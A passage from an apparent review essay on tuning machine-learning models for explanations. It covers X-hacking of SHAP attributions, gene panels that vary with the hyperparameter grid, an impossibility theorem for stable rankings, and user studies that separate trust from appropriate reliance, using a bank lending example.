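| Equal weights | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Bureau ratio only | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Opposite signs | 9 | −3 | 0.6 |

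Changes this small would hardly affect the AUC, but they greatly change the explanation. For an applicant who is one standard deviation above the reference on both ratios, the Shapley values equal the weights in the table. In the bottom row, a higher bureau ratio appears to lower the risk. Monotone constraints on both ratios would exclude that model but allow the other three.

The freedom to choose an explanation depends on the correlation between the two ratios. If the correlation were 0.5, moving all 6 points from one ratio to the other would change a typical prediction by 6 points, and the difference would probably show up in the validation error.

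### One search, two purposes

If the bank's loan officers trust the bureau's figures more than the applicants' own, the bank can pick an accurate model that relies on the bureau ratio. It can also look for an accurate model that makes little use of the branch code.

A dishonest bank could run the same search to mislead a regulator. Suppose it wants to show that age plays no role in its decisions, and it also records the length of each applicant's credit history, which rises with age. It trains many models and reports an accurate one with a small attribution for age. Both banks can set an accuracy tolerance and, among the models that meet it, pick the one with the lowest average absolute SHAP value for one input. The only difference is that the honest bank uses branch code as that input and the dishonest bank uses age.

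The code is the same for both uses, so the difference must lie in what the bank claims afterwards. The bank can truthfully say that it chose a model that gives age little weight. It can't conclude from this that age has little to do with its decisions, because the model may get the same information from the length of the credit history. It also can't conclude that age has little to do with default, because other equally accurate models may have given age a large weight.

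### How easily a search changes the answer

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, named the abuse after p-hacking, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and report only those with a significant result. The SHAP values in an X-hacked report are correct for the reported model, but the analyst deceives by leaving out the other models. This makes X-hacking harder to detect than tampering with the explanation.

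To measure how easily this could happen, Sharma and colleagues trained a baseline random forest with default settings on each of 23 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They then ran automated machine-learning software on each dataset for an hour. The software tried many combinations of model type, data preparation and hyperparameters, and optimised only for accuracy. They then checked whether the baseline's most important input was still among the top three in the models that were more accurate.

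In about a third of the datasets, none of the more accurate models displaced that input from the top three. In a similar share, almost all of them did. An analyst has the most opportunity to mislead when the more accurate models disagree about how much an input matters. If nearly all of them agree that it matters less, the untuned forest was the exception, and an honest analyst would report the same thing as a dishonest one.

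For example, models trained on a heart disease dataset disagreed about height. In some models that beat the baseline, the SHAP values for height fell as height increased, which suggests that taller people have a lower risk. In other models, including the baseline, the values rose or showed no trend. An analyst could publish a plot from a model where they fell as evidence that being tall protects against heart disease.

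In a further experiment, the search optimised accuracy and the explanation together. For each of the baseline's four most important inputs in every dataset, 92 in total, it looked for accurate models with a low attribution for that input. Sharma and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with random sampling over 12 hours and report that Bayesian optimisation was on average about three times faster. On most inputs, it matched random sampling's best result three hours early, and on the rest, random sampling was ahead by 55 minutes. The reported speedup seems to compare these two leads rather than the methods' running times.

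For 20 of the 92 inputs, neither search found an acceptable model. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that these inputs resist manipulation. But they define "acceptable" by accuracy alone, so the forest may simply have been hard to beat on those datasets.

When the goal was only to push the top input out of the top three, the directed search succeeded within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, with a median time of 47 seconds. It took 55 minutes on German Credit but about two minutes on another credit dataset. Sharma and colleagues computed SHAP values for just 100 cases per model, so noise in the attributions may have helped some candidates qualify.

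They also simulated data to find out what makes an input vulnerable. A search could reverse the direction of an input's SHAP values without losing accuracy only when other inputs contained the same information. They conclude that when all inputs are independent, manipulating the explanation always reduces accuracy. In practice, people usually accept a small loss. If they accept a loss of 0.01 in AUC, a search can drop any input that contributes less than that, even if no other input can replace it.

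Sharma and colleagues present no case of X-hacking in real research or business. Their experiments show that it is feasible and takes few resources, but not how common it is.

### A gene panel that depends on the grid

Even an analyst who doesn't want a particular answer can end up with one of several possible explanations. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) studied models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Researchers in this field often publish a "gene panel", a list of the genes with the most influence on their models, and laboratories may use it to decide what to investigate.

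Bensmail split the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways. For each split, she trained 100 logistic regressions, each with a different penalty on large weights, for a total of 10,000 models. Lowering the hyperparameter $C$ strengthens the penalty.

Average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but their most important genes were different. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strong penalties in 73 of the 100 splits and for weak penalties in none. The gene CCK was among the top 50 for strong penalties in 2 splits and for weak penalties in 87. All models within a split were trained on the same patients, so the penalty must account for the difference.

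Correlated genes are a likely reason. A penalty on squared weights favours models that spread weight across similar inputs. In the debt example, weights of 3 and 3 have a sum of squares of 18, while 6 and 0 have 36. When Bensmail replaced the genes with uncorrelated combinations of genes, the difference between the two groups of models disappeared. She cautions that this step also discards information, so the result doesn't prove that correlation was the cause.

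She then simulated a common way of producing a gene panel. Each simulated researcher drew ten of the splits, tried ten penalties around a central value, averaged the explanations of the resulting 100 models and reported the top 50 genes. She simulated 50 researchers for each of seven central values, and the table shows four of these values. The "closest model" is the one of a researcher's 100 models whose top 50 genes best match the reported panel.

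| Centre of the grid ($C$) | Closest model ($C$) | Strong-penalty genes reported | Weak-penalty genes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

The last two columns cover 11 genes that were reliably important only under the strongest penalties and 4 that were reliably important only under weak ones.

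Across all 350 researchers, the centre of the grid and the $C$ of the closest model had a rank correlation of 0.92. This number exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the closest model comes from the researcher's own grid and so can't be far from its centre. Picking a random point from each researcher's grid would already give a correlation of about 0.7. The reported genes are stronger evidence. No researcher whose grid was centred at 0.01 reported any of the four weak-penalty genes, while every researcher whose grid was centred at 10 reported all four. The average accuracies of these two grids differed by 0.06 percentage points.

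The choice of grid could also affect which genes a laboratory studies. Bensmail assumed that each researcher would set aside the 25 genes common to both ends of the range and follow up the ten best remaining candidates. Researchers using grids centred at 0.01 and 10 would then share only 2.4 of their ten candidates, but these centres differ by a factor of 1,000. With two grids that both covered the middle of the range, one of them scikit-learn's default, they would share 7.9.

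The strongly penalised models were slightly more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. A researcher could cite that as a reason to prefer the genes those models rely on, but few would notice a difference of a fifth of a percentage point, and a routine hyperparameter search is not designed to determine which genes matter.

### Different types of model

The search may also include several types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four types of tree model and logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only test cases for which all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression.

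The disagreement often involved sensitive inputs. On a dataset for predicting income, XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, whereas logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might object to the logistic regression and approve XGBoost, even for people for whom both models make the same prediction.

These models differed slightly in accuracy, though, with logistic regression averaging 79.2% and the tree models 81.8–82.7%. Two models can also both predict "yes" when one gives it a probability of 51% and the other 99%. Some of the differences between the models' explanations may therefore come from differences in their predictions.

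Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which trees can represent and a linear model cannot, and argues that more data will not close it. This is plausible, but where interactions matter a lot, the linear model should also predict less accurately and so fall outside the Rashomon set.

In a controlled experiment, Thackshanaramana compared the explanations of models trained on identical data. The correlation was 1.000 for two XGBoost models with different random seeds, against 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. The perfect correlation may mean very little because, as Bensmail points out, boosted trees are identical for every seed unless training samples rows or columns at random. The experiment may therefore have compared each model with a copy of itself. In another of Thackshanaramana's comparisons, pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, barely higher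 than the 0.509–0.525 for models of different types. A bank that restricts its search to one type of model will often reduce the range of explanations, but it can't count on getting only one.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, as the theorem by Caraker and colleagues on correlated inputs implies. It defines the three conflicting properties of a ranking as follows:

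- The ranking is faithful to a model if it puts input $j$ above input $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is larger.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one of any two inputs above the other, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, some model gives the first a larger attribution than the second, and another model does the reverse. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

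The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose one of the bank's models relies more on the stated debt ratio and another relies more on the bureau ratio. A complete ranking must place one ratio above the other. If it places the stated ratio higher and is stable, the same ranking applies to the model that relies more on the bureau ratio, so it is not faithful to that model. Placing the bureau ratio higher leads to the same contradiction with the other model. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a computer program that verifies each logical step.

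The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, which, as stated, does not require either model to be accurate. A useless model that ignores the stated ratio would satisfy half of it. The theorem matters to the bank only if two accurate models rank the inputs in opposite orders.

Caraker and colleagues prove that equally accurate models can rank two inputs in opposite orders when the inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. If a model gives the two inputs different attributions, swapping the inputs before they enter it produces a new model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking.

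Real inputs are rarely strictly interchangeable. If some applicants understate their debts, the bureau ratio predicts default slightly better, and with enough data the best models will rely on it more. The experiments suggest that rough similarity between inputs is enough to make their order of importance vary between models, but that high correlation alone is not. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast-cancer dataset. Two measures of the size of cell nuclei, with a correlation of 0.98, had opposite orders of importance in 48% of comparisons between two models. Another pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order changed in only 2% of comparisons.

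Part of this instability came from evaluating each model on its own test set. When all models used the same test set, the share of input pairs whose order changed in more than 10% of comparisons fell from 37% to 23%.

It is also unclear how much the true effects of two inputs must differ before their order becomes stable. For simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the true effects, one table gives a reversal rate of 48% and another gives zero.

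When the bank tells an applicant why the current model refused a loan, the explanation only has to be faithful to that model and doesn't need to be stable. The theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking for any single model. The conflict arises when the bank draws conclusions about borrowers in general, or when a regulator expects the reasons to stay the same after next year's retraining.

### Registering the search and reporting its results

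Sharma and colleagues suggest that analysts register their plans before they start, in enough detail to cover the models and hyperparameters an automated search might use. The bank's written list of expectations is a start, but a search for a model that matches the list will often find one, so a match is weak evidence that the list is right. Before the search, the bank should also fix the types of model, the range of each hyperparameter, the accuracy tolerance, the explanation method and its reference, and the rule for choosing the final model.

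This stops the bank from changing its choices after seeing the results, but it doesn't make those choices neutral. Even if Bensmail's simulated researchers had all registered their grids in advance, their gene panels would still have depended on where the grids were centred.

A complete list of trials lets readers check how common an explanation is among the accurate models. Suppose the bank reports that 80 of its 625 models came within 0.01 of the best AUC, and that age was outside the top three inputs in 12 of the 80. Readers then know that "age hardly matters" describes a minority of those models. But a dishonest analyst can delete trials or run the first search in secret.

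A complete list can also mislead. A search for models with a low attribution for age will produce many of them, so the explanation the bank wanted will seem common. The report therefore has to state what the search optimised, or include a second search for accuracy alone.

### Comparing the explanation with those of other good models

An auditor with access to the data can run an independent search and plot a histogram of the explanations from all the good models it finds. Sharma and colleagues propose using this histogram to detect X-hacking, since a reported value far out in the tail would be suspicious, though not proof. A bank that imposed a sensible monotone constraint might also end up in the tail, because most unconstrained models behave differently. Conversely, a manipulated result could sit in the middle if many accurate models happen to give the desired explanation. The histogram's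 shape also depends on which models the search covers, just as the gene panels depended on the grid.

Thackshanaramana applies a similar idea to individual cases. For one applicant, the bank would compute the rank correlation between the SHAP values of every pair of good models and take the average. In a test with four models, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time when the average was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. The cut-offs come from the same datasets as the test, so they may work less well elsewhere. Still, the bank could use the average to identify refusals that it should not explain with a single confident list of reasons.

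Averaging the attributions of many retrained models is another option, and Caraker and colleagues recommend it for correlated inputs. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between two inputs' average attributions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. To keep the chance of the wrong order at or below 5%, the bank needs about

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

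models. With a difference of 1 percentage point and a standard deviation of 3, that is 25 models. For the two measures of nucleus size in the breast-cancer data, the formula gives about 120. If the inputs are truly interchangeable, no number of models will separate them, and the bank should report a tie.

An average describes the training procedure rather than the model the bank uses, and it may not resemble any of the models behind it. Bensmail reconstructed a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation and retrained the model on 20 random samples of the patients. The model closest to the average had only 23 of the 50 genes with the highest average importance in its own top 50, and no gene was in the top 50 of all 20 models. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.883, so they were not all equally good, although some of that spread comes from using test sets of only 183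 patients.

### Claims that all good models support

The most cautious remedy is to claim only what every good model supports. Bensmail describes a method of this kind by Laberge and colleagues (2023), which keeps a statement such as "credit score matters more than age" only if it holds in every model within the accuracy tolerance. Suppose three good models have these average absolute SHAP values, in percentage points:

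| Input | Mostly stated ratio | Both ratios | Mostly bureau ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Stated debt ratio | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Bureau debt ratio | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Late payments | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Credit score matters most in all three models, so the bank can report that finding. The order of the stated debt ratio and late payments differs between models, so the bank has no basis for ranking one above the other. But if the bank treats the two debt ratios as one group, their total is 10 points in every model, so it can say that debt matters more than late payments. To compute a group's total, the bank should add the signed SHAP values for each applicant before taking absolute values. Otherwise a model with weights of 9 and −3 on the two ratios would appear to use debt twice as much as it does.

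The drawback is that few genes may remain. In the gene study, Bensmail tried the looser rule of keeping every gene in the top 50 of at least 70% of a researcher's models. With one explanation method, this left 24 genes on average and none of the 11 that were specific to the strongest penalties. In the radiation example, the same rule left four genes, and a threshold of 90% usually left none. A short list may be a valid result, but it can also mean that the threshold was too strict, and readers can't tell which from the list alone.

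Whether a claim counts as shared also depends on which models the bank has trained. A wider search or a looser tolerance can add a model that contradicts an earlier claim, so the bank should report its search range and tolerance along with the claims. Agreement among the good models does not rule out a shortcut, since all of them may rely on the branch code.

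## Whether users' trust improves

A bank might still tune for explanations despite these limits, hoping that its loan officers will trust the model more. "Trust" can mean that an officer likes an explanation, says they trust the model, follows its predictions, or follows them only when they are right. The most direct experiment on tuning measured only how people rated the explanations, which gives little evidence of whether they would make better decisions.

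### Liking, trusting and relying

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with advice from AI. They treat trust as an attitude, which people can report in a questionnaire, and reliance as behaviour, which researchers can observe. People can rely on a model they don't trust, as when an officer distrusts a model but has to use it. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and following only the right advice. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice.

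Suppose the bank's model predicts whether each of 100 past applicants defaulted, and 80 of its predictions are correct. Three officers see the predictions, and an officer who rejects a prediction decides the opposite.

| Officer | Right predictions followed (of 80) | Wrong predictions followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
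| Selective | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |
| Unselective | 62 | 16 | 78 | 66 |

The selective and unselective officers follow the model equally often, so they score the same on a measure of reliance, although one makes 20 more correct decisions than the other. The officer who always follows the model scores highest on that measure and catches none of the model's errors.

More appropriate reliance would justify tuning for explanations if the benefit outweighs the loss in accuracy. More reliance of any kind would help only if officers currently ignore a model that is better than they are. Higher stated trust is useful only if it leads to better reliance. Making an explanation likeable could be a reasonable goal for a letter to refused applicants, who have no prediction to accept or reject, as long as the letter stays faithful to the model.

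A short formula shows how the benefit and the cost compare. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $a$ the share of right predictions that officers follow and $b$ the share of wrong ones. The share of correct decisions is

$$p\,a+(1-p)(1-b).$$

Suppose a model tuned for accuracy has $p=0.80$, $a=0.90$ and $b=0.60$. The officers are then right 80% of the time, no better than the model alone. Now suppose tuning for explanations lowers $p$ to 0.79 but also lowers $b$ to 0.50. The officers are now right 81.6% of the time, so the tuning was worth the lost accuracy. But if the new explanations also make officers a little more suspicious of right predictions, and $a$ falls to 0.88, the figure drops back to 80.0%. Right predictions are so much more common than wrong ones that the small drop in $a$ cancels the gain from a much larger drop in $b$.

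### People who rated explanations during a search

The most direct evidence comes from *Interactive Personalization of Classifiers for Explainability using Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Chandramouli, Zhu and Oulasvirta, 2023). In this study, twelve students and staff at Aalto University in Finland each spent about seven hours rating explanations while a search tuned an image classifier for both accuracy and their ratings.

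The classifier was a pretrained network that learned to recognise ten breeds of cats and dogs. KernelSHAP explained its predictions by dividing each image into segments and shading the ones that mattered to the prediction. The search varied three hyperparameters: the network's learning rate, its dropout rate, and the amount of blurring before segmentation. The blurring is part of the explanation method, so changing it can alter an explanation without altering the classifier.

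In each of 20 rounds, the search proposed new settings, the computer retrained the network, and the participant rated explanations of the same 12 images. Everyone did this twice, once with 12 pictures of Chihuahuas and once with three breeds of dog. Retraining took about ten minutes, so participants alternated between two computers. They scored each explanation from 1 to 10 on how much of the animal's body it covered, how much of the animal's main features it covered, and how well it avoided the background, and the search used the average of these scores.

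Most participants ended up with a broad Pareto front. Moving from its most accurate end to its best-rated end typically raised the rating by about 2 points and lowered accuracy by up to 2%. Because the classifiers were about 97% accurate to begin with, this drop could raise the error rate from 3% to about 5%. Chandramouli and colleagues measured accuracy on the validation images that guided the search, so the drop may differ on new images.

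The ratings were more reliable than one might expect from a search over noisy scores. Participants next rated explanations of 40 new images without knowing which settings had produced each explanation. For each participant, the researchers used the settings with the best or, occasionally, second-best ratings. They compared these with a network tuned for accuracy alone, for which an experimenter had chosen the blurring separately.

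Participants gave higher ratings to the explanations from their own settings, both for breeds they had rated during the search and for other animals. The F statistics, which compare the average difference with how much it varied between participants, were 173 after tuning on Chihuahuas and 154 after tuning on three breeds. Any value above about 4.8 would have been statistically significant. Participants also ranked the explanations from their own settings as more sensible.

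In another test, Chandramouli and colleagues kept the accuracy-tuned network and changed only the blurring to each participant's preferred value. Compared with the default blurring, the ratings were better for familiar breeds and almost the same for other animals, and the rankings showed no significant preference. This suggests that much of the original gain came from changing the network. However, the two tests compared the participants' settings with different blurring values, so the gain may have been smaller here because the default was a better choice than the experimenter's.

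### What the ratings measured

The experiment shows that a search can find explanations that people rate more highly, and that the improvement carries over to new images. It did not measure trust or reliance. Participants never had to decide whether a prediction was right, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better-rated explanations would have helped them notice errors such as a mislabelled beagle.

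The ratings may not even reflect much personal preference. Participants first practised on 30 explanations, and the researchers showed them the ideal rating after each one. Eleven of the twelve then chose the animal's head as its main feature, and the twelfth chose the face. A program given outlines of each animal and its head could probably have produced similar scores. The ratings therefore resemble the plausibility score that Dembinsky and colleagues computed from outlines of the garments.

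A plausible explanation can hide a shortcut, so high ratings don't show that trust in the model is warranted. To measure warranted trust, researchers have to compare people's confidence with how often the model is right.

This experiment seems to have no published replication, and no follow-up from 2025 or 2026 that adds a measure of reliance. Its twelve participants came from one university and used a rating scale that the researchers taught them, so it is a good demonstration of feasibility but not much more.

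### A claim about industrial software

A recent survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026), appears to offer stronger evidence. It discusses AutoML, software that automatically chooses a type of model and its hyperparameters, and states that building explanation stability into an industrial AutoML system "improves user trust and system reliability". The source for this claim is *Towards Efficient and Explainable Automated Machine Learning Pipelines Design*, the 2022 doctoral thesis of Garouani, who is also a co-author of the survey.

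In the abstract, Garouani presents AMLBID, a tool that learns from earlier datasets which algorithms suit which data, recommends a model for a new task, and offers several levels of explanation so that users can inspect the result. Garouani describes the tool as "oriented towards" contributing to trust, but the abstract doesn't mention a search for stable explanations, any participants or any measurement of trust. A trial showing that stability raises trust would be an important result, so one would expect the abstract to include it. The survey seems to have reported the tool's purpose as a finding about its users.

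*XAutoML* (2022), which presents a visual tool for inspecting what AutoML software has built, also shifts between outcomes, from trust to understanding. It starts from several studies in which data scientists distrusted AutoML, mainly because they could not see how it worked, but the result it highlights from its own user study is a significant increase in users' understanding of the models and the search. Better understanding can reduce trust, though, if the model is bad. Jenytin's master's thesis on explanations in AutoML, *Should a machine be trusted?* (2021), states the aim more carefully, as enabling users to match their trust to the system's actual reliability.

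### Trust and reliance in the wider research

Many more studies examine explanations in general, although they rarely involve tuning. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

This correlation is small by the usual standards, though Atf and Lewis call it moderate. Its square is 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. If half the people in an experiment saw explanations and half did not, the same correlation would mean that average trust was 0.4 standard deviations higher among those who saw them. A random person who saw explanations would then have about a 61% chance of reporting more trust than a random person who did not.

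The narrow interval applies to the average correlation and doesn't show how much the studies disagree. Atf and Lewis also calculated the average assuming that every study measures the same true correlation, which gave an interval less than half as wide. If all 90 studies were equally large, the difference in width would imply true correlations ranging from about 0 to 0.4. Explanations may therefore increase trust a fair amount in some settings and not at all in others.

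Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. When people rate both the explanations and their own trust, those who like a system may rate everything highly, which would produce a correlation even if the explanations had no effect. Trust can also come from things other than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where participants trusted a carbon footprint calculator largely because they believed that researchers had built it and not a company, and the detailed account of its calculations made little difference.

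Even a real increase in trust does not necessarily improve decisions. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made a decision, saw an AI's prediction and could then change their decision. The researchers left out cases where the first decision matched the prediction, and grouped the rest by the person's last reported level of trust. Across the tasks, trust correlated with over-reliance at 0.50 to 0.78 and with under-reliance at −0.90 to −0.74. Over-reliance was highest among people who reported a trust of 9 or 10. These correlations are based on group averages, which usually correlate more strongly than individual decisions do, so trust probably predicts a single decision less well.

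If tuning raises everybody's trust, officers will probably reject fewer right predictions and accept more wrong ones. Suppose the share of right predictions they accept, $a$, rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and the share of wrong predictions they accept, $b$, rises from 0.50 to 0.70. With a model that is 80% accurate, correct decisions increase from 74% to 78%. With a model that is 60% accurate, they fall from 68% to 66%. In this example, the extra trust helps only if the model is more than two thirds accurate. A bank that doesn't know how accurate its model is on new applicants therefore can't tell whether raising trust will improve its decisions.

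Experiments that measure appropriate reliance directly have mixed results. In Raees and Papangelis's review, interventions such as adding explanations improved it in 7 studies, worsened it in 5 and had no clear effect in 6. This count doesn't account for the size of the studies or their effects, and 20 of the 22 studies used novices, who may respond differently from experienced loan officers. But it gives little reason to assume that a better explanation will make people better at spotting errors.

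### Why an explanation may not expose an error

In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people reason with explanations. Twenty students saw five attributes of a case, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity, and thought aloud while guessing what a model would predict. Everyone who saw signed attributions added up the bars for each answer, mostly looking at the largest, and chose the answer with the bigger total. When the bars showed importance but not direction, some students became confused and ignored them.

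SHAP values sum to the difference between the model's prediction and the reference, whether the prediction is right or wrong. An officer who adds up the bars for a refused applicant will therefore reach the model's answer, even if the longest bar belongs to the branch code. To catch that error, the officer needs to know enough about lending to question whether the branch code should affect the decision. Rawshan and colleagues chose tasks in which students would have little prior knowledge, so professionals may be more critical.

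Earlier experiments had similar results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that simple, transparent models did not help people catch errors. Rawshan and colleagues cite this work as showing that explanations can even make a model's mistakes harder to detect, and note that its experiments were large enough that they would probably have detected a benefit if there were one. Searches that reward models with few inputs and interactions may therefore produce models that are easier to follow without necessarily helping people notice mistakes.

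### The missing experiment

The question needs a trial in which the same people do the same task with two models, one tuned for accuracy alone and one tuned for accuracy and explanations. The bank could run it with its own loan officers:

1. Choose past applicants whose outcomes the bank knows and whom neither search has used. These can only be people who received a loan, since nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.
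2. Randomly assign the applicants to the two models for each officer, and randomise which model the officer uses first. Both models should have the same explanation method, settings and screen layout.
3. For each applicant, ask the officer for a decision, show the prediction and its explanation, and ask for a final decision. Do not reveal the outcome during the trial.
4. Count how often officers switch to the model's answer when it is right and how often they switch when it is wrong.

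An officer can only switch to the model's prediction when their first decision differs from it, so the trial needs many applicants. Suppose the bank wants to detect a fall from 60% to 50% in how often officers switch to a wrong prediction. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it needs about 385 wrong predictions per model where the officer's first decision was right. If an officer sees 100 applicants with a model that is 80% accurate, 20 predictions will be wrong, and the officer's first decision might be right in ten of those. The trial would then need about 39 officers, each assessing 100 applicants with each of the two models. It would need more if officers differ widely in how they respond to the explanations.

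The two models will also make different predictions, so if officers do better with the model tuned for explanations, the reason may be that its errors are easier to spot. For example, they may concern applicants whom any officer would recognise as unusual. A separate group of officers should therefore use both models without explanations. If the advantage is just as large in that group, the explanations did not cause it. The bank can also compare results for applicants who get the same prediction from both models, so that only the explanation differs.

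The main result should be the share of correct final decisions, because it reflects any accuracy lost in tuning. The two switching rates help explain that result. If officers switch more often to right and wrong predictions alike, the tuned explanations have made the model more persuasive without helping officers judge its predictions.

Officers should also rate the explanations and fill in a trust questionnaire after using each model. This would show whether ratings like those in the Aalto experiment predict better decisions. If they do, a bank could use the ratings in later searches without running a full trial each time.
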